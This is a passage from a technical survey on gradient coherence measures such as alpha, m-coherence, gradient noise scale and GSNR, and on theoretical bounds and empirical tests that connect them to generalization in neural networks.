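In the "random" dataset, the sixth entry of every gradient is zero. Each gradient has squared length r², and the mean gradient has squared length r²/4. Alpha is 1/4 and m-coherence is 1, so a step on one example helps only that example.

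In both datasets r² cancels, so alpha stays constant until the error reaches zero. The ratio then becomes 0/0, and Chatterjee and Zielinski set it to 0. More generally, if a fraction f of each gradient's squared length comes from a shared component and the private components are orthogonal and equally long, m-coherence is 1 + (m − 1)f. The "real" dataset has f = ½.

### The gradient noise scale

By the definition of the gradient covariance S, tr(C) = |g|² + tr(S). Dividing by |g|² gives

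1/α = 1 + tr(S)/|g|²

The last ratio is the gradient noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* connects to the choice of batch size. The variance of the batch gradient falls as 1/B, where B is the batch size, so when B equals the noise scale, the noise in the batch gradient has the same expected squared length as the mean gradient. The gradient of a much smaller batch is mostly noise, while a much larger batch takes more computation for little improvement. The noise scale is 0.6 for the "real" dataset and 3 for the "random" one.

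The gradient noise scale is a simplified version of the theory's optimal batch size, tr(HS)/gᵀHg, and the two are equal if the curvature is the same in every direction. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the noise scale with the critical batch size, above which larger batches give sharply diminishing returns. Over 433 training runs, the noise scale followed the general trend but tended to be too high for image classifiers and too low for language and diffusion models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the critical batch size directly.

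These tests concern training speed, but some of their results apply to alpha because it is a function of the noise scale. In one of Aach and colleagues' language models, the noise scale changed by nearly a factor of ten when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and 16. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) also reports that changing the learning rate partway through training shifted the noise scale in the direction theory predicts, though changing the batch size did not. A difference in alpha between two runs may therefore come from their learning rates.

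Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale rose as training loss fell, and that it was roughly the same across model sizes at equal training loss. So a larger model can have a lower alpha simply because it fits the data better. Comparing models at the same training loss removes this effect.

### Diversity and signal-to-noise ratio

*Gradient Diversity* (2017) introduced another ratio to study how well SGD scales to large batches: the sum of the squared gradient lengths divided by the squared length of the summed gradient. This ratio is the reciprocal of m-coherence, although Chatterjee and Zielinski describe it as the reciprocal of alpha. *GIFT* (2026) gives its value as 1/m for m identical gradients and 1 for orthogonal ones.

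For a fixed number of examples, diversity ranks models in the opposite order to alpha. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, report that diversity did not correlate with generalization in their experiments, so alpha computed over the same examples would probably have been no better a predictor. Their own measure, Ω, is the mean inner product between the gradients of different examples, divided by the square of the mean gradient length. They compute it within each class and average over classes.

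*Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) of a single parameter as the square of its mean gradient divided by the variance of its gradient over examples, and relates this ratio to the growth of the generalization gap. For a single parameter, alpha equals GSNR/(1 + GSNR).

The table compares the measures on the two datasets and on the one-parameter model with gradients 3, 1, −1 and 1.

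| Measure | "Real" | "Random" | 3, 1, −1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean inner product | 1.25r² | 0.25r² | 1 |
| Sign stiffness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine stiffness | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum cosine | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Alpha | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| m-coherence | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Gradient noise scale | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient diversity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ω, ignoring classes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| GSNR | 1/3 for private weights, infinite for the shared one | 1/3 for private weights | 0.5 |

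In the last column, cosine stiffness is 0 because three pairs agree and three conflict. m-coherence is still above 1 because the largest gradient agrees with two examples and conflicts with only one. The private weights have the same GSNR in both datasets. Only the shared weight's GSNR differs, so the coherence in the "real" dataset comes from that weight.

### Computing alpha in one pass

1. Fix the parameters and choose m examples.
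2. Compute the gradient of each example. Add it to a running vector G, and add its squared length to a running total Q.
3. m-coherence is |G|²/Q, and alpha is that number divided by m.

For the "real" dataset, |G|² = 20r² and Q = 8r², which gives 2.5 again. The method takes time proportional to m and doesn't need to store all the gradients. Mehta and colleagues point out that |G|² − Q is the sum over pairs, excluding self-pairs. Cosine stiffness can also be computed in one pass by scaling each gradient to length 1 before adding it, although both Mehta and colleagues and Chatterjee and Zielinski treat it as requiring every pair. Sign stiffness and the minimum cosine do require every pair, and a sample of 3,000 examples has about 4.5 million pairs.

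Standard software returns only the average gradient over a batch, so computing individual gradients takes extra work. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) describes a shortcut for computing their lengths. As in K-FAC, one example's weight gradient is the outer product of the layer's input a and output gradient b, so its squared length is |a|²|b|². An ordinary backward pass already produces a and b.

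The shortcut fails for sequences because a language model applies each layer to every token, so a sequence's gradient is a sum over tokens. Gray and colleagues compute each sequence's gradient as a step in computing the batch gradient, and the extra arithmetic does not grow with sequence length. They also found that they could predict the noise scale of a whole 111-million-parameter transformer well from its normalization layers alone, which they could measure without slowing training.

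### Bias in small samples

Alpha measured on a small sample is too high. The mean of m gradients still contains noise, which adds tr(S)/m to its expected squared length, so the measured alpha is about α + (1 − α)/m. With one example, the measured alpha is always 1. If the supply of "real" examples were unlimited, each with its own private feature, the true alpha would be 0.5, but the four-example sample gives 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625.

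The bias can be much larger than the quantity itself. If the true alpha is 0.0001, a sample of 500 examples will give about 0.0021. Leaving out self-pairs corrects this:

corrected α = (m-coherence − 1)/(m − 1)

This gives 0.5 for the "real" dataset and 0 for the "random" one. The noise-scale estimators that Gray and colleagues use apply the same correction and also work with batches of any two sizes. In their simulations, the standard error for a given number of examples was always smallest when the smaller batch was a single example. The numerator and denominator are both noisy, so practitioners usually smooth each one separately over many steps before dividing.

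m-coherence does not settle to a fixed value as the sample grows. With a true alpha of 0.001, it is about 51 on 50,000 examples and 101 on 100,000. Values from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

### Batch normalization

With batch normalization, an individual example has no gradient of its own, because its loss depends on the other examples in the batch. Chatterjee and Zielinski first tried evaluation mode, which normalizes with stored averages instead of batch statistics, as Jastrzębski and colleagues do for the Fisher trace. But when the loss was changing quickly, the stored averages lagged behind and greatly inflated the measured coherence. Evaluation mode also ignores how each example affects the others through the batch statistics.

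Their solution is to measure the alpha of whole batch gradients, α_B, and work backwards. A batch of k examples has 1/k of the noise, so

α = α_B / (k − (k − 1)α_B)

If batches of 100 have an alpha of 0.5, for example, the alpha for individual examples is 0.5/50.5, or about 0.01, so an alpha from batch gradients means little without the batch size. Calculating the individual alpha this way is faster than measuring it directly because it doesn't require individual gradients. The two methods gave virtually identical results on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, without batch normalization.

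### What the averages hide

The alpha of a whole network is a weighted average of the alphas of its layers, where each layer's weight is its share of the mean squared gradient length. If one layer has 10% of the weight and an m-coherence of 1, and the rest of the network has an m-coherence of 40, the overall value is 36.1, even though every example pushes that layer in its own direction. Chatterjee and Zielinski found a similar case when they trained AlexNet on random pixels. The first layer had an m-coherence of about 1, but the whole network looked coherent. Measuring each layer separately takes little extra work because the running sums already contain the necessary terms.

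A few large gradients can also dominate alpha. Suppose 99 examples have the same gradient, of length 0.1, and one mislabelled example has an orthogonal gradient of length 10. m-coherence is then 1.96 out of a maximum of 100, while cosine stiffness is 0.98. Alpha correctly describes the step, which mostly benefits the outlier, but it doesn't show that the other 99 gradients agree. Cosine stiffness has the opposite weakness, because it gives negligible gradients the same weight as large ones.

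Alpha is also lower when the model has already fitted some of the examples. If only a fraction p of the examples still have non-zero gradients, alpha is p times its value on those examples. Setting two of the four "real" gradients to zero reduces m-coherence from 2.5 to 1.5, although the remaining two agree as much as before. A fall in coherence late in training may therefore mean only that fewer examples are left to learn. Computing alpha separately on examples with high loss would help distinguish this from growing disagreement between gradients.

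### Tokens or sequences

For language models, an example can be a token or a whole sequence. A sequence's gradient averages the gradients of its tokens, as a batch does, so alpha is higher for sequences than for tokens. If tokens were independent, a noise scale of one million tokens would correspond to about 977 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and alpha would rise from 0.000001 for tokens to about 0.001 for sequences. The conversion is approximate because tokens in one text share a topic and a context. Summing the token losses instead of averaging them gives long sequences larger gradients and more influence on alpha.

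Published measurements differ on this choice. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) uses the mean cosine between 32 held-out sequences. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) works with tokens and measures how much the changes in their losses cancel:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

D is 0 if all the token losses move in the same direction and approaches 1 as decreases on some tokens offset increases on others. Computing D requires only the token losses at two checkpoints, not gradients, but it reflects the combined effect of all the steps between them.

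Measured coherence also depends on which parameters' gradients are compared. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) measures cosines between gradients only in a small GPT-2 model's embedding layer, which stores a vector for each word or word piece. The gradients of two texts can agree in that layer because the texts use the same words.

### Form or content

A high inner product shows that two examples push the parameters in similar directions, but not what the examples have in common. Fort and colleagues found that images from related CIFAR-100 classes had more similar gradients than images from unrelated ones, even though they had not trained the network on those groupings. They concluded that stiffness is sensitive to meaning. But images from related classes also tend to look alike, and the experiment did not separate the effect of meaning from that of appearance.

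Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated task from answer format in language models. They took five question-answering benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, arithmetic, science and code, and wrote each in seven answer formats. Two formats asked for a binary judgment, four for a choice among labelled options, and one for JSON. For 64 examples in each of the 35 datasets, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens. They excluded the embedding tables so that shared vocabulary could not make the gradients more similar.

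They then averaged the cosines between examples from different datasets. Noise within each dataset lowers this average, so they divided it by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within the two datasets. If both are 0.1, a raw average of 0.04 becomes 0.4. The corrected figure measures how closely the datasets' average directions align, and individual examples align less closely.

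Gradients from datasets with the same answer format but different tasks had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, while gradients from the same benchmark with different answer formats had a cosine of about 0. Answer format remained the stronger influence across four model families, at sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining checkpoints through post-training.

The design may favour format, because in six of the seven formats the answer is only a word, letter or number, so the model could mostly be learning which kind of token to produce. Kim and colleagues also examined the data chosen by LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning examples by gradient similarity to a target benchmark. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, LESS selected examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. For BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it selected examples with worked-out reasoning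 at 2.4 times their share, or 1.7 times under a different labelling. These results extend the pattern to longer answers, but they are weaker evidence because task and format did not vary independently in that pool.

A fine-tuning dataset in which every answer has the same format could show high coherence even if its examples have little else in common. Rewriting some answers in another format and measuring again would show how much of the coherence depends on the format.

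## What theory says the measures can predict

The inner product of two examples' gradients determines how much a small training step on one example changes the loss on the other. If the other example is held out, this change measures generalization. Averaging the change over a training set gives the simplest theoretical link between coherence and the generalization gap. Other arguments cover a whole training run, but they need stronger assumptions and give much looser results.

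### One training step

Let g and S be the mean and covariance of the per-example gradients over the full data distribution. Suppose we draw n fresh examples from it and take one small gradient step on them.

1. The average gradient of the n examples is g + e, where e is the sampling error. It has mean zero and expected squared length tr(S)/n.
2. The step is −η(g + e), so the training loss falls by about η|g + e|². The expected fall is η(|g|² + tr(S)/n), because the cross term g·e averages to zero.
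3. A held-out example has expected gradient g, so the held-out loss falls by about η(g + e)·g. The expected fall is η|g|².

The ratio of held-out to training improvement is therefore

|g|² / (|g|² + tr(S)/n)

The part of a gradient step that comes from sampling error lowers the loss on the examples that produced the error but, on average, doesn't change the loss on other examples. Each such step widens the generalization gap by η tr(S)/n.

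The ratio equals 1/(1 + noise scale/n), so it is close to 1 if the training set is much larger than the gradient noise scale. For large n, it is also about 1 − 1/(m-coherence), with m-coherence measured on the n training examples. An m-coherence of 1 gives a ratio of 0, 2 gives 0.5, and 40 gives 0.975. Computing the ratio requires no held-out data.

For small samples, the last formula needs an extra factor of n/(n − 1). The "real" four-example dataset has an m-coherence of 2.5, which gives 4/3 × (1 − 1/2.5) = 0.8. The "random" dataset has an m-coherence of 1, which gives 0. A direct calculation at the start of training gives the same values. In the "real" dataset, the mean training gradient has squared length 1.25r², and its inner product with the held-out example's gradient is r² because they share only the sixth entry, so the ratio is 0.8. In the "random" dataset they share no entries,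 so the inner product is 0.

The ratio can be high even when alpha is low. With a million training examples, an alpha of 0.0001 gives a ratio of 0.99. So although high coherence implies a small gap for a given n, a small gap may just mean that there is a lot of data.

### After the first step

The derivation assumes that training and held-out examples have the same distribution of gradients. This is true at initialization, or if every batch contains only new examples, because the parameters do not yet depend on the examples in the batch. Once the model has trained on an example, it fits that example better than an unseen one, so their gradients differ systematically.

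On the "real" dataset, the training loss falls from 0.5 to 0 and the held-out loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02, so the ratio of the held-out drop to the training drop over the whole run is 0.96. The formula gives 0.8 at every step, which would leave a final gap of 0.1 instead of 0.02. The formula overestimates the gap because the held-out example keeps a larger error than the training examples, so later changes to the shared weight reduce its loss more.

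The formula can also be too optimistic. Its value is never negative, even when a model overfits and its held-out loss rises while its training loss falls, which is the case an early-stopping rule has to detect.

### The GSNR version and its tests

Liu and colleagues derive the same ratio and rewrite it in terms of each parameter's gradient signal-to-noise ratio, r_j:

ratio = 1 − (1/n) Σ_j W_j / (r_j + 1/n)

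W_j is the share of the expected training improvement that comes from parameter j. In the "real" dataset, the shared weight contributes 80% of the improvement and has infinite GSNR, so it subtracts nothing. The private weights contribute the other 20%. With an unlimited supply of private features, their true GSNR is 0, so they subtract the full 0.2. Using the GSNR of 1/3 measured on the four examples would give 0.91, which is too high because a small sample inflates GSNR just as it inflates alpha.

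To test the formula, Liu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001. They varied the number of training examples from 1,000 to 15,000, the share of random labels from 0 to 50%, and the width of the network. For each setting they drew ten training sets, trained a model on each, and compared the actual ratio of test to training improvement with the ratio the formula predicted.

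The two were nearly equal early in training. By epoch 2,500, when training had converged, they differed more but were still highly correlated. On CIFAR-10 the match was imperfect from the start, which Liu and colleagues attribute to batch normalization. The correlation there stayed strong only until training began to converge. These correlations are less impressive than they look because the settings differ greatly in label noise and in training-set size, which appears in the formula. They do not show how well GSNR would rank models trained on the same data.

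GSNR distinguishes real labels from random ones. On CIFAR images with real labels, Liu and colleagues found that the average GSNR rose early in training and stayed high. With random labels it stayed low throughout, even though the training loss reached zero in both cases. The underlying agreement between gradients was modest, as the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign for a typical parameter rose only from about 50% to 56%.

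The rise in GSNR seems to depend on the network learning features. In a toy problem, a two-layer network with 20 hidden units learned to multiply its two inputs from 200 examples. The second layer's GSNR rose when both layers trained, but fell and stayed low when Liu and colleagues froze the first layer. They propose that a feedback loop causes the rise. Training the earlier layers changes a weight's mean gradient, and one term in that change always has the opposite sign to the weight. If the weight is positive and its mean gradient is negative, this term makes the gradient more negative. The next step then increases the weight, which strengthens the term. The derivation does not estimate the other terms and covers only the numerator of GSNR, so it makes the rise plausible but does not prove it.

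### A rule for each parameter

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, turn the one-step argument into a training method. Take a batch of b examples, make a small step on all but one, and record the improvement on the example left out. Averaged over the choice of that example, the improvement is η times

|g_B|² − tr(S_B)/(b − 1)

where g_B and S_B are the mean and covariance of the gradients within the batch. Each parameter contributes its own squared mean minus its variance over b − 1. A parameter's update therefore helps unseen examples, to first order, only if its GSNR in the batch is above 1/(b − 1).

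With all four "real" examples in one batch, the threshold is 1/3. The private weights have a GSNR of exactly 1/3, so the rule never updates them. Only the shared weight trains. It reaches 1, and the model predicts the held-out label perfectly. On the "random" dataset, the rule updates no weights, so the model memorizes nothing. Chatterjee and Zielinski get the same result on both datasets by replacing the average gradient with the median of each entry.

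Litman and Guo added a version of this rule to the AdamW optimizer and tested it on division modulo 97. Networks often fit the training data for this task long before they generalize, a delay known as grokking. The modified optimizer reached 95% held-out accuracy at step 5,950, while ordinary AdamW took until step 29,450. They also fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between answers, after swapping 30% of the preferences. Its accuracy in ranking answers rose from 0.566 to 0.641.

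These are good results for a training method, but the theorem behind the rule requires each batch to be independent of the training history. The division task has only about 2,300 training examples, so even a batch size of one would repeat examples well before step 5,950. The theorem therefore does not cover the rule's success on that task.

### From one step to a run

Litman and Guo also compare how signal and noise accumulate over many steps of SGD. A consistent gradient moves the predictions in proportion to training time. Noise from mini-batch sampling moves them in a random walk, so its effect grows only with the square root of time. Training four times as long therefore quadruples the effect of the signal but only doubles that of the sampling noise.

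Memorization has a systematic part too, because training repeats the same mislabelled examples in every epoch. Litman and Guo show that this part shrinks as the training set grows, if replacing two training examples barely changes the relevant gradients. That assumption, a form of algorithmic stability, may not hold in networks that can fit random labels.

Another of their theorems shows that patterns of training error that never move the parameters during the run cannot affect any held-out prediction, so label noise that remains in them is harmless. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) extends the theory and finds that knowing a training direction affects held-out predictions is not enough to tell whether the held-out loss will rise or fall, which limits the theory's use for prediction. It also gives an example in which the held-out loss reaches its target arbitrarily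 long after the training loss does, even though the neural tangent kernel never changes.

### The stability theorem

Chatterjee and Zielinski try to derive stability from coherence instead of assuming it. They build on a 2016 proof by Hardt, Recht and Singer that SGD is stable if training is short enough. That proof does not depend on the data, so it cannot separate real labels from random ones. The new theorem adds alpha. For T steps on m examples,

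|expected gap| ≤ (L²/m) Σ_t η_t √(2(1 − α_t)) Π_{k>t} (1 + η_k β)

Here α_t is the coherence just before step t, L is an upper limit on the length of any per-example gradient, and β is an upper limit on how fast a gradient changes as the parameters move. The product runs over all steps after t.

The proof compares two coupled training runs:

1. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same sequence of examples, except that the second run has a fresh example z′ in place of one training example, z.
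2. The runs are identical until this example comes up. With one example per batch, the step then separates them by η|g_z − g_z′|. The expected squared distance between two random gradients is 2(1 − α) times their mean squared length, so the expected separation is at most ηL√(2(1 − α)).
3. On average, one step in m uses the replaced example, which gives the factor 1/m. Larger batches include it more often but dilute it equally, so the batch size cancels.
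4. At each later step the two runs compute gradients at different parameters, which can multiply the separation by up to 1 + ηβ.
5. A separation of δ changes the loss on any example by at most Lδ. The second run trained on z′ and the first did not, so the average difference in their losses on z′ is the expected gap.

Early coherence matters most in this bound because an early separation has more steps in which to grow. If ηβ is 0.01 and training lasts 1,000 steps, the bound multiplies a separation at the first step by about 20,750 and one at the last step by 1. This weighting assumes the worst case. In an actual run, the two sets of parameters may move back together, which would make early coherence matter less. The emphasis on early coherence also doesn't fit well with Chatterjee and Zielinski's own measurements, which show low coherence at the start of training. When they trained ResNet-50,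 an image classifier, on ImageNet, m-coherence began near 1 and took a few epochs to reach its peak of about 40.

The growth factors make the bound too large to be useful numerically. In full-batch training, the largest curvature is often close to 2/η, so ηβ is at least about 2, and the separation can triple at every step. After 100 steps, the growth factor is about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

The coherence term has a separate weakness. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured the peak of 40 on 50,000 examples, so alpha was only 0.0008, compared with the 0.00002 it would be for orthogonal gradients.

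| | Alpha | √(2(1 − α)) | One-step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-coherence of 40 | 0.0008 | 1.4136 | 0.975 |
| m-coherence of 1 | 0.00002 | 1.4142 | 0 |

The alpha term in the stability bound differs by 0.04%, while the one-step ratio covers nearly its full range. The term falls to half its maximum only when alpha reaches 0.75. Chatterjee and Zielinski acknowledge that the bound is extremely loose and that alpha matters in it only when alpha is close to 1. They conjecture that the coherence of individual layers would give a tighter bound.

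The one-step calculation suggests that the stability theorem leaves out the effect of coherence on training speed. A step widens the gap by η tr(S)/n, and tr(S) is 1 − α times the mean squared gradient length, so this growth is also nearly the same for both rows of the table if the gradients are equally long. But the training loss falls 40 times as fast when m-coherence is 40, so the gap has less time to grow before the model fits a coherent dataset. The theorem takes the number of steps, T, as given, so any such benefit enters its bound only through a smaller T.

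According to the theorem, more coherence means a smaller upper bound on the generalization gap, with everything else equal. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that a model with low coherence can still have a small gap because the training set is large or training was short, so a small gap does not imply high coherence.

### Information in the parameters

A model that memorizes its training set must store information about it. The mutual information between the parameters and the training set, I, measures how much. It is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the final parameters given one training set and their distribution over all possible training sets. If the parameters do not depend on the data, I is zero. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that

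|expected gap| ≤ √(I/(2n))

With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the mutual information I is below 1,000 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), or 0.02 nats per example. A network that fits 50,000 random ten-class labels must store at least 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000 nats. The bound is then above 1, so it correctly guarantees nothing. Mutual information can therefore distinguish learning from memorization in principle, whereas Rademacher complexity cannot.

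Calculating I is difficult. If the initialization and batch order are fixed, SGD's final parameters are an exact function of the data, and I can be infinite. Adding random noise to every update makes I finite but worsens training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) adds the noise only in the proof.

They imagine a second sequence of parameters that receives the same updates as the real run, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every entry at each step. The gradients still come from the real run, so the imagined sequence ends at the real final parameters plus the accumulated noise. The information in this noisy endpoint is at most the sum of the information that each step adds. Two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and centres a distance a apart have a KL divergence of a²/(2σ²). A step therefore adds little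 information if its gradient is close to what other data would have produced. For a loss between 0 and 1 the result is

|expected gap| ≤ √((1/n) Σ_t (η_t²/σ_t²)(V_t + Γ_t)) + P

V_t is the gradient dispersion, the expected squared distance between the batch gradient and the mean gradient over the whole data distribution. For a fresh batch of b examples, V_t is tr(S)/b. Γ_t is the change in that mean gradient caused by the accumulated noise. P compares the final noise's effect on the training loss with its effect on the held-out loss, and it is small if the solution is flat. More noise reduces the first term and usually increases P.

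Once training reuses examples, V_t also includes any systematic difference between the training gradients and the true mean gradient. Measuring that difference requires more than the training data, so an estimate of V_t from training batches can miss part of the overfitting.

Neu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their bound. For a single pass over the data in small batches, it does not shrink as n grows if the step size is of the classic order 1/√n. With steps of order 1/n it shrinks as n^(−1/3), but steps that small would hardly train most networks in one pass. The bound also improves with batch size, although they note that networks trained with large batches tend to generalize worse in practice.

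### A bound that follows the gap

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove Γ_t by using a slightly different definition of dispersion. With a constant learning rate and constant noise, and if the noise does not reduce the held-out loss, their bound is approximately

gap ≤ A/σ + ½Tσ² tr(H), with A² = (η²/(4n)) Σ_t V_t

where H is the Hessian at the end of training. The virtual noise is imaginary, so σ can take whatever value makes the bound smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ³ = A/(T tr(H)), and the bound becomes

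gap ≤ (3/2) (A² T tr(H))^(1/3)

The formula multiplies the gradient noise along the trajectory by the curvature at its end. The Takeuchi information criterion also combines noise and curvature, but only at the final parameters.

The formula is usually too weak to serve as a guarantee. Suppose a network trains for 10,000 steps on 50,000 examples with a learning rate of 0.01, an average dispersion of 1 and a final Hessian trace of 100. The bound on the generalization gap is then 2.6, but the gap cannot exceed 1. To lower the bound to 0.1, the product of the dispersion and the Hessian trace would have to be about 17,000 times smaller.

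The bound's trend may still be informative. Wang and Mao estimated the bound for a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST and for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. In both cases, it closely followed the measured gap as they changed the network's width or the share of random labels. Unlike classical bounds based on model size, it fell as the networks got wider. These experiments varied only width and label noise, so they don't show whether the bound can be used to compare learning rates or optimizers. Raising the learning rate increased the trajectory part of the bound and decreased the flatness part, so the net effect on the bound is unclear.

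Wang and Mao also tracked dispersion during training and saw three phases when the labels were noisy. Dispersion first fell quickly while training and test accuracy rose together. It then climbed to a peak as the two accuracies separated, and fell again as the network finished fitting the noisy labels. A single low reading could therefore mean either that memorization has not started or that it is nearly complete. The bound avoids this ambiguity by adding up dispersion over the whole run.

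In another test, they shortened the gradient whenever it became longer than it had been a fixed number of steps earlier. On MNIST with 20% random labels, test accuracy stayed at about 80%, where the maximum was about 82% because the test labels had the same noise. The result supports a link between growing gradients and memorization, but shorter gradients also slow training, which by itself would delay memorization.

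### Letting the noise depend on the run

The bounds so far add equal noise in every direction, which is wasteful if the curvature is uneven. If two directions have curvatures 20 and 1 and equal gradient dispersion, shifting noise from the steep direction to the shallow one can reduce the sum under the square root by 29% without increasing the flatness penalty. Neu and colleagues allow such uneven noise, but only if its shape is fixed before training, when the curvature is unknown.

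*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) relaxes this condition. The noise at each step may depend on all the earlier parameters, batches and gradients, but not on the current noise or anything later. For example, it could depend on the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps.

However, noise shaped by the run can reveal information about the training data. Unless the shape could also be worked out without the private details of the training set, the bound gains another term, the KL divergence between the noise used and a permissible reference. This term can be large. In a model with a million parameters, using 10% more variance than the reference in every direction adds about 2,300 nats in a single step, more than twice the 1,000 nats allowed for the whole run in the earlier example. Partohaghighi's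 result makes the theory more flexible, but it does not necessarily make the bound smaller.

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) studies convex problems that gradient descent is known to learn. It proves that the virtual-noise argument fails to show this for some of them, even if the noise level is chosen with full knowledge of the problem and the data distribution. A large bound from this argument is therefore weak evidence that a model will generalize badly.

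### Where Fisher geometry enters

The Fisher matrix appears indirectly in Wang and Mao's formula. In the ReLU classifiers for which H and F have the same trace, the Fisher trace at the end of training can replace tr(H). This step is not fully rigorous, because the theorem requires a loss that is twice differentiable everywhere, and the loss of a ReLU network is not. The formula also uses the final trace, so it does not explain why a trace from the first few epochs should predict generalization.

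*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) notes that the bound would still hold if Fisher information directly replaced mutual information, but it would probably be vacuous because the Fisher quantity is generally much larger. F is also computed without the true labels, so it differs between real and random labels only because training on them leads to different parameters. The paper instead proposes an indirect connection, in which SGD tends to settle where Fisher information is low and this reduces the information stored in the weights.

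*Fisher Width* (2026) instead uses F to measure the size of the set of models under consideration, and uses that size to bound the gap. The bound requires a limit on the length of every loss gradient after rescaling by the inverse of F, and confident mistakes make this limit very large. In the one-parameter logistic model with x = 1, the squared rescaled gradient of a misclassified example is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. It is 99 at p = 0.99 and 9,999 at p = 0.9999.

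Some papers use "Fisher information" for a different quantity. *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (2026) gives a limit on how fast SGD can transfer information about the data-generating process into the weights. Its Fisher information measures how sensitive the distribution of trained weights is to that process, whereas F measures how sensitive the predictions are to the weights, so results about one do not carry over to the other.

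*The Information Geometry of Local Generalization Dynamics* (Athanasakos, 2026) gives the most direct link between Fisher geometry and the growth of the generalization gap. It treats each training update as a small perturbation and approximates the information bound locally, much as ½dᵀFd approximates the KL divergence between nearby models. The change in the gap is then at most a penalty given by the expected squared length of the perturbation. Athanasakos proves that the natural gradient, F⁻¹g, is the best update under this penalty.

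A two-parameter example shows why F changes the preferred direction. Suppose F is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and both entries of the gradient are 1. A step d scaled so that dᵀFd = 1 lowers the loss, to first order, by about 2 if it follows the ordinary gradient and by about 10 if it follows the natural gradient. The natural gradient lowers the loss more for the same change in the predictions because it moves further along the parameter that barely affects them.

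In Athanasakos's experiments, the local bound closely tracked the training dynamics. The theory favours one update direction over another that is otherwise comparable, but an upper limit on each change in the generalization gap does not determine which of two trained models has the higher held-out accuracy.

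## How to test a claimed predictor

An upper bound on the generalization gap can shrink while the gap itself grows, so theory alone cannot show that a measure predicts generalization. That requires evidence from many trained networks. Researchers usually train networks with different settings, compute the measure on each one, and check whether networks with higher values have larger gaps. The result depends on which settings they vary and how they summarize the comparison.

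### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same models. Each pair of models scores +1 if the model with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is the average score over all pairs. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if they are reversed, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For a measure that should rise as the gap falls, such as alpha, success means a τ near −1.

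Suppose four networks differ in depth and learning rate:

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 20 points |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 7 | 17 points |
| C | 8 | 0.01 | 2 | 12 points |
| D | 8 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 points |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) and two incorrectly (A–B and C–D), so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

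τ depends only on the order of the values. If a formula predicted gaps of 40, 34, 24 and 20 points for these networks, τ would be 1 even though every prediction was twice the true gap. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, therefore judges numerical predictions by the coefficient of determination, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average gap. For the doubled predictions above, R² would be −13.9.

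### One hyperparameter at a time

In both pairs that the measure ranks incorrectly in the example, the networks differ only in learning rate. Anyone who used this measure to choose a learning rate would choose the wrong one every time, even though τ is positive.

To expose such failures, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) compute τ separately for each hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth or learning rate). For hyperparameter i, they compute τ within each group of models that differ only in i, then average over the groups to get ψ_i. Ψ is the mean of the ψ_i over all hyperparameters. In the example, ψ is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so Ψ is 0.

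Jiang and colleagues also consider a hypothetical measure that ranks depth perfectly and otherwise guesses at random. On their models it would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11. But Ψ is still an average. A Ψ of 0 could come from random guesses or, as in the example, from perfect success on one hyperparameter and complete failure on another, so the separate ψ values are more informative.

### The conditional-independence test

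A high ψ for learning rate could mean either that the learning rate changes the measured property, which then changes the gap, or that it changes both independently. Jiang and colleagues try to distinguish these cases with a test from causal inference.

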